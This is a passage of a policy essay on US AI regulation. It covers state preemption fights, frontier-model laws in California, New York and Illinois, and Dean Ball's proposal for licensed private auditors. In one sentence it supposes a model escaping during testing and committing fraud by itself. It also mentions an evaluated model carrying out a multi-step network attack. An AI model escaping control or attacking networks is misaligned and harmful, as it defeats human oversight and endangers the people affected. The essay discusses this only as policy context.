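Industry lobbying better explains why the campaign persisted than why it began. Stan (2026) writes in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that is trying to preempt state AI laws. The super PAC launched only after the Senate vote, but investors had argued for preemption earlier. Thierer's April comments quote a venture capital firm's warning that a patchwork of state laws would "cripple Little Tech", and his testimony that September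 cites three articles from the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies. Industry evidently supplied arguments to the think tanks as well as borrowing theirs, so their influence is hard to separate.

Competition with China gave Republicans a reason to hurry and an excuse for overriding states. But it does not explain why they chose a moratorium, since a lawmaker worried about China could just as reasonably want a strict national standard for the security of AI models.

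Thierer gave supporters of a moratorium arguments and probably helped make it a familiar option. There is no good evidence that the House would have passed a different bill without him.

### Who should run the experiment?

Lichfield accepts that conflicting rules for AI developers could do harm, and he would support a narrow moratorium on such rules. But he says most state AI laws deal with how people use AI, and compares them to speed limits, which don't tell carmakers what to build. He would let states pass as many of these laws as they like and study the results, arguing that lawmakers would learn more from 50 experiments than from a pause.

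This is a fundamental objection to Thierer's proposal. During a moratorium, officials can find out which harms existing law fails to prevent, but not whether an AI-specific rule would have prevented them or what it would have cost.

Other critics were more concerned with who has the right to decide than with evidence. States have long held general powers to protect their residents' health and safety, and the House bill would have limited those powers for a decade. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to reject it. But Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, endorsed a moratorium even though he had signed his state's AI law.

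Thierer gave his fullest reply in Thierer (2025), *AI at a Crossroads*, which he presented to a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. He argues that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce to stop states from putting up barriers to it. States would keep their general laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms. He also argues that state experimentation fails if one or two large states can impose their rules on everyone. A company may find it cheaper to follow California's rules nationwide than to build separate products, and then a state that prefers lighter rules never gets to test them.

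That is a good reply about laws for developers, but it weakens Thierer's complaint about a patchwork. If companies follow the strictest state's law everywhere, they face something close to a single national rule. He can still object that California wrote it, but the burden of 50 conflicting rules mostly disappears. The reply also barely applies to laws on how AI is used, because New Hampshire's deepfake law does not bind a campaign in Texas.

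In the same testimony, Thierer partly shared Lichfield's position. He told Congress it could distinguish between developing AI and using it, and listed law enforcement, education and election processes as areas where states could still make AI policy. But he wanted states to address most other harmful uses through general laws, while Lichfield would let them write AI-specific laws.

He also accepted a larger federal role, proposing that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee the safety of frontier models, with more authority and money from Congress. He thought new federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules might be acceptable too. In 2024 he had wanted to block any new general-purpose AI regulator. The two positions are compatible if the Center mainly develops standards and tests, but the more authority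 Congress gives it, the more it would resemble the regulator he had opposed.

### After the Senate vote

By November 2025, Republican leaders were looking for another way to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed, and Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* judged that the industry had used up a lot of political capital and gained very little.

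President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* connects the order to David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and describes it as a sequel to the failures in Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The White House therefore also published a legislative framework that urges Congress to preempt state laws, according to Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*. In the R Street Institute's *Chilly reception from Democrats signals challenges for Trump's US AI framework*, Thierer says Democratic opposition could make a federal bill very hard to pass, but he sees a chance if the White House can win over a "small handful" of Democrats.

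Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill of June 2026 would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that these are laws on AI development. On that point, the draft is closer to Thierer's later proposals than the 2025 bill was.

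That same month, press reports described a different bargain, its terms still only rumoured, in which technology companies would back a set of online safety bills in return for some preemption. Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow rejected it in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). One of the bills would make app stores verify the age of every mobile user. Another, the Kids Online Safety Act, would in their view push platforms to remove lawful speech that might cause anxiety or depression. They also expected "Swiss cheese" preemption that left existing state rules in place. Thierer had wanted preemption for two years, but he thought this version was not worth much and that the deal would sacrifice too much free speech.

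While Congress argued, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier models covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

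Frazier and Thierer warned in June 2025 that bills in New York and Illinois would burden small laboratories and start-ups with different reports and audits. The reporting rules differ, but a company that reports within 72 hours can meet both New York's and California's deadlines. New York's revenue threshold also exempts the small firms that Thierer worries about most. The Illinois audits are a heavier burden, and the patchwork would become a more serious problem if other states required different audits.

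The day after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Thierer (2026) predicted in *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* that they would spend more time on investigations and subpoenas than on working with the White House, and would probably not pass a comprehensive AI law. He expected states to act instead, with more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, new rules on robots, and stricter moratoriums on data centres.

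Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, made the opposite forecast on the same day. He expects Congress to pass a strong frontier AI bill in early 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and only narrow preemption. He thinks Republicans will be readier to defy Trump after such a defeat, and that Trump might even sign the bill. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, stresses that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation, and hopes this will produce a moderate law. Thierer's forecast looks safer for the next few months, since a new law needs either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. The law Hashim expects would create the kind of federal licensing that Thierer designed his moratorium to prevent.

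## Dean Ball at Mercatus, the White House and OpenAI

Dean Ball opposes federal licensing too, but he has spent about two years designing an alternative. He was a research fellow in Mercatus's Artificial Intelligence & Progress Project, and in October Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) introduced him as a Mercatus fellow on the podcast episode *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*. By then he had worked in and around think tanks for a decade. His *Biography* lists the Manhattan Institute, where he oversaw a book prize named after Hayek, and Stanford's Hoover Institution, so his respect for markets probably predates Mercatus.

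In April 2025 he became a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He left in August for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank where he had earlier been a non-resident fellow (*Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow*, 2025). His biography also mentions an undated visiting fellowship at the conservative Heritage Foundation.

OpenAI then hired Ball to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, from 6 July 2026. The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and how AI companies, governments and society fit together, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). Ball reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. A separate department handles OpenAI's lobbying.

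### Drafting the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Ball's biography calls him its "primary staff drafter", the foundation credits him with "a key role", and Dina's headline calls him "Trump's AI architect". The biography's description is the most exact, because a staff drafter combines proposals from across the government into one text and can argue for his own, but senior officials decide what stays. Three of those officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, who ran the science office; David Sacks; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser.

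Thierer would like much of the plan. Agencies were to look for rules that hold AI back, to speed up permits for data centres, and to set up places where companies could try AI tools under lighter rules. When awarding discretionary money for AI, they were also to consider whether a state's AI laws might undermine the use of that money. This was much weaker than the moratorium the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier.

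Other parts of the plan draw little on permissionless innovation. It calls for federal investment in AI research, scientific data and manufacturing. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, and would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Thierer's exception for catastrophic physical harm could cover the evaluations and the screening. The export controls on AI chips, which the plan proposes to tighten, are harder to reconcile with his principle because they require a chipmaker to get a licence before it sells.

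Ball had been lukewarm about those controls just before he entered government. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) wrote that they had worked reasonably well, but complained that a narrow restriction on China had grown within about two years into rules for data centres around the world. He warned that further controls built into the chips, such as location tracking, would give rival countries more reason to make their own chips. Yet under the plan, agencies are to explore location checks on advanced chips. Ball may have changed his mind, or he may equally have written down a policy that other people wanted.

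In a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball guessed that the government had carried out 30% to 40% of the plan, with good progress on connecting large users to the electricity grid and on military use of AI. He regretted that the plan contains almost nothing on how to govern dangerous AI. He said that few people in the administration were ready for the subject, and that the plan covered only what the executive branch could do without new laws. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay published the same month in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he added that some officials and outside allies had played down catastrophic risks, and he apologised for not having countered them more forcefully.

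### How private governance would work

Ball's April 2025 paper takes its view of regulators from public choice economics, which studies officials and lobbyists as people with interests of their own. James Buchanan, one of the Mercatus Center's three intellectual heroes, helped found the field. Ball expects a single federal AI regulator to attract lobbyists from every profession that AI threatens. Lawyers, for example, might ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review an AI system's legal work. He also doubts that a government agency could adopt new technology quickly enough, and asks why Americans who distrust monopolies accept one in regulation.

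He takes much of his answer from a 2023 proposal for competing private regulators by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In Ball's version, a legislature, preferably Congress, creates a commission. Some seats go to officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress and the president fill the rest. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry. It can investigate them and periodically reviews their licences, but has no general power to write rules.

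A developer can then sign up with one of these bodies or stay out of the system. If it signs up, it must meet the body's published safety and security standards and pass an annual audit. The standards might cover how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, or whether the developer monitors for criminal use.

In return, the developer gains protection from tort lawsuits, which are civil claims for compensation, when someone else's misuse of its model causes the harm. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud people, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. They could still sue the developer if its model escaped during testing and committed the fraud by itself, and civil rights and consumer protection laws would apply as before. Ball says legislators could narrow the protection, for instance by limiting full protection to incidents that cause less than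 $500 million in damage.

This protection does not apply to developers that act recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private body can withdraw it from a company that breaks the standards. If a private body ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every company it certified then loses its protection.

Ball designed that last penalty to answer the objection that developers who choose their own overseers may pick the most lenient, forcing stricter bodies to relax their standards to attract anyone. In his example, companies A and B sign up with the same lax body. If B's model then causes a disaster, the commission revokes the body's licence and A loses its protection too, so A has a reason to avoid lax overseers from the start.

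This works only if A worries more about a future disaster at a rival than about the cost of a strict audit today. The commission might also hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, especially if one body certifies most of the industry. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument and says he wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. He doesn't specify whether victims of the original disaster could sue B after revocation. If revocation affected only later harms, B could escape liability for the disaster that led to A losing its protection, unless B had been grossly negligent or worse.

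Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favours stronger AI rules, objects on more practical grounds. It says an independent market for such audits does not yet exist, so the government should check developers first and gradually hand the work to private bodies it has approved. Ball replies that organisations like METR, which evaluates AI models, and Fathom, which promotes independent verification, have already made a start. He is not a neutral judge of their readiness, since his biography lists METR among the groups he advises and Fathom among his fellowships. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, would accept either private or government vetting but insists that Congress make it mandatory.

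By June 2026 Ball was open to that, writing that Congress could require certification of the largest developers or reward it with legal protection or government contracts. The auditors would begin by checking whether a company follows its own published safety framework. Ball concedes that critics can fairly call this a weak test, but he says that the leading companies are currently best placed to write good standards and that auditors working inside them would learn how to improve the standards.

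The draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would similarly have government-licensed private bodies audit frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Ball welcomed the draft as very close to his own proposal, but the resemblance does not show that the bill came from it, because Hadfield and Clark had published the basic idea two years before he did.

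### What Ball keeps of permissionless innovation

Ball's main objection to SB 1047 is that it would have exposed developers to negligence claims over what their customers did with a model. He thinks intelligence has too many uses for such claims to work. He points out that victims of phone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. He also imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should be liable for everything anyone does with it.

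The telephone comparison is limited because a telephone line only carries the swindler's words, while a model may write them, and its developer can sometimes spot the request and refuse it. Ball's position is his sharpest break with Thierer, who relies on lawsuits instead of permits. Ball would remove many of those lawsuits and have auditors inspect participating companies in advance.

He has not been entirely consistent about this. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025), a model bill, would have Congress declare tort law better suited to AI than "static regulations or licensure", but his paper warns that a single bad ruling could throw the American AI industry off course. He could prefer tort law to regulation and private governance to both, but the warning does not express much confidence in the courts.

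The bill would require developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years to publish a safety framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks and when they would stop training or releasing a model. Ball counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also bar states for three years from imposing new duties on developers concerning algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Ball, like Thierer, calls this a "learning period", but Ball's version is much narrower, and states could still regulate how people and businesses use AI.

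Ball takes catastrophic risk more seriously than Thierer did in 2023. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that he was a "regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" who still worried about the future. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and that he called the use of AI for bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously". Ball also said in the interview that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", a view very similar to those in Thierer's book.

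If Ball is right about the risks, Thierer's exception for catastrophic harm would justify some of the rules Ball wants, but his proposals go further. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want frontier AI laws to cover large developers as companies, whatever models they make. Such a law could reach a company's internal practices before anyone had identified a dangerous product. Ball argues that legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics soon go out of date, and that some of the most important decisions will concern systems a company uses only internally. The Carnegie Endowment eventually published the paper, but a footnote in Ball's April paper lists it as a Mercatus publication, so he evidently thought it could appear under the Mercatus name.

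He has also shown interest in having the Federal Trade Commission announce that it would not treat a narrow agreement among AI companies to slow down as a cartel. Permissionless innovation offers little support for a coordinated slowdown, even a voluntary one.

Ball shares Thierer's goal of a national law that preempts state AI laws, but disagrees about which state laws are the problem. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois are among the best-written state AI laws, and that their transparency rules are remarkably similar. He would make them federal law. He thinks the real patchwork is in state rules on pricing, deepfakes and chatbots that offer therapy, and that supporters of preemption have put too much effort into attacking the frontier laws.

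### Review before release

In spring 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step corporate network attack that would take people 20 hours. The *New York Times* then reported that the Trump administration was considering a system to review frontier models before release.

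Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubted that the president could make companies take part in testing AI models. They concluded that the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, was a poor fit for compulsory testing. They suggested that companies voluntarily give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation two or three weeks to test a model before its general release. If the tests revealed a serious danger, the government's cybersecurity agency could use existing funds to help hospitals, election offices and others prepare.

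On 2 June President Trump signed an order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers before broad release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The government could see a model up to 30 days early. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, but Just Security points out that it creates a benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities, which a mandatory system would need.

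Ball argued that the order had in effect created a licensing system. He objected most to the secrecy, because most of the details were classified and intelligence agencies would run the testing. The government might test models the public did not know existed against standards nobody could disclose.

Ball had himself proposed voluntary testing only a month earlier. His version differed in an important way, because it relied on a civilian agency and public evaluations. But he and Frazier had argued that companies would cooperate to avoid headlines about bypassing federal tests before a cyberattack. That pressure could make his own scheme compulsory in practice too.

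Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to shut off Fable and Mythos. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) compared this to a country with no drug regulator suddenly banning a cancer drug because a few patients had ended up in hospital. He thought the United States had gone from too little oversight to far too much. In his interview, he attributed the decision to real security concerns, inexperience and bad relations with Anthropic, but said he didn't know the proportions.

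By late June OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. He also argued that developers need large numbers of users to find out which safeguards work. This is Thierer's case for trial and error, applied to the most powerful models. The objection that some mistakes can't be corrected applies here too, and Ball accepts that a cautious first release is probably prudent.

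Anthropic's two models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Its title describes the government's actions as a de facto licensing system, which is also how Ball reads them.

### From the White House to OpenAI

The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks officials' ties to industry, profiled Ball on 5 August 2026 in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a title that makes the group's disapproval of him clear. The profile sets his government experience and ties to the administration alongside his job at OpenAI. The usual worry about such moves is that officials will go easy on an industry they hope to join, and that companies hire them partly for their contacts.

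In June, before the profile appeared, Ball had told The Cognitive Revolution his reasons for the move. He said AI companies were becoming a new centre of political and economic power, and he could not understand them properly from outside. He said he would stay free to publish his own views. He also said he would have resigned from the White House over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic if he had still been there. His reasons are plausible, but he still has a conflict of interest.

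Ball proposed legal protection for AI developers more than a year before OpenAI hired him, so the job probably did not prompt that proposal. His criticism of the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to separate from the job, because he had already accepted it when he spoke out. He disclosed this, and he had made much the same criticism when the government restricted Anthropic.

His views on frontier policy are also close to his employer's. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asks Congress to build a national framework on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, much as Ball does. A public disagreement with OpenAI on something that affects its business would be a better test of his independence.

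Ball made his best-known argument since joining OpenAI in October, when he urged a Harvard audience to reject the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In November he adapted the lecture for OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his. He was criticising the industry as a whole, which is easier than criticising his employer.

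### Where the alumni disagree

Ball thanks Thierer in the acknowledgements of his April 2025 paper, but the two disagree about actual laws. Thierer warned that the audit requirement in Illinois would burden small laboratories, while Ball counts it as a win and wants similar checks nationwide.

Huddleston opposes a federal AI agency, whereas Ball's commission would be a new federal body for AI, though a small one with narrow powers. Both condemned the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. She stressed the threat to free speech, while he called it an unnecessary fight that the government had many ways to avoid.

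Dourado differs from Ball mainly in what he expects AI to do. Ball wrote in 2025 that frontier systems may soon automate many kinds of knowledge work, from marketing to advanced mathematics. Dourado could accept that and still expect slow growth as long as housing and energy stay constrained.

Since 2024 Thierer has moved somewhat closer to Ball's view on federal oversight of frontier models, but they still disagree about whether courts or auditors should do most of the overseeing.
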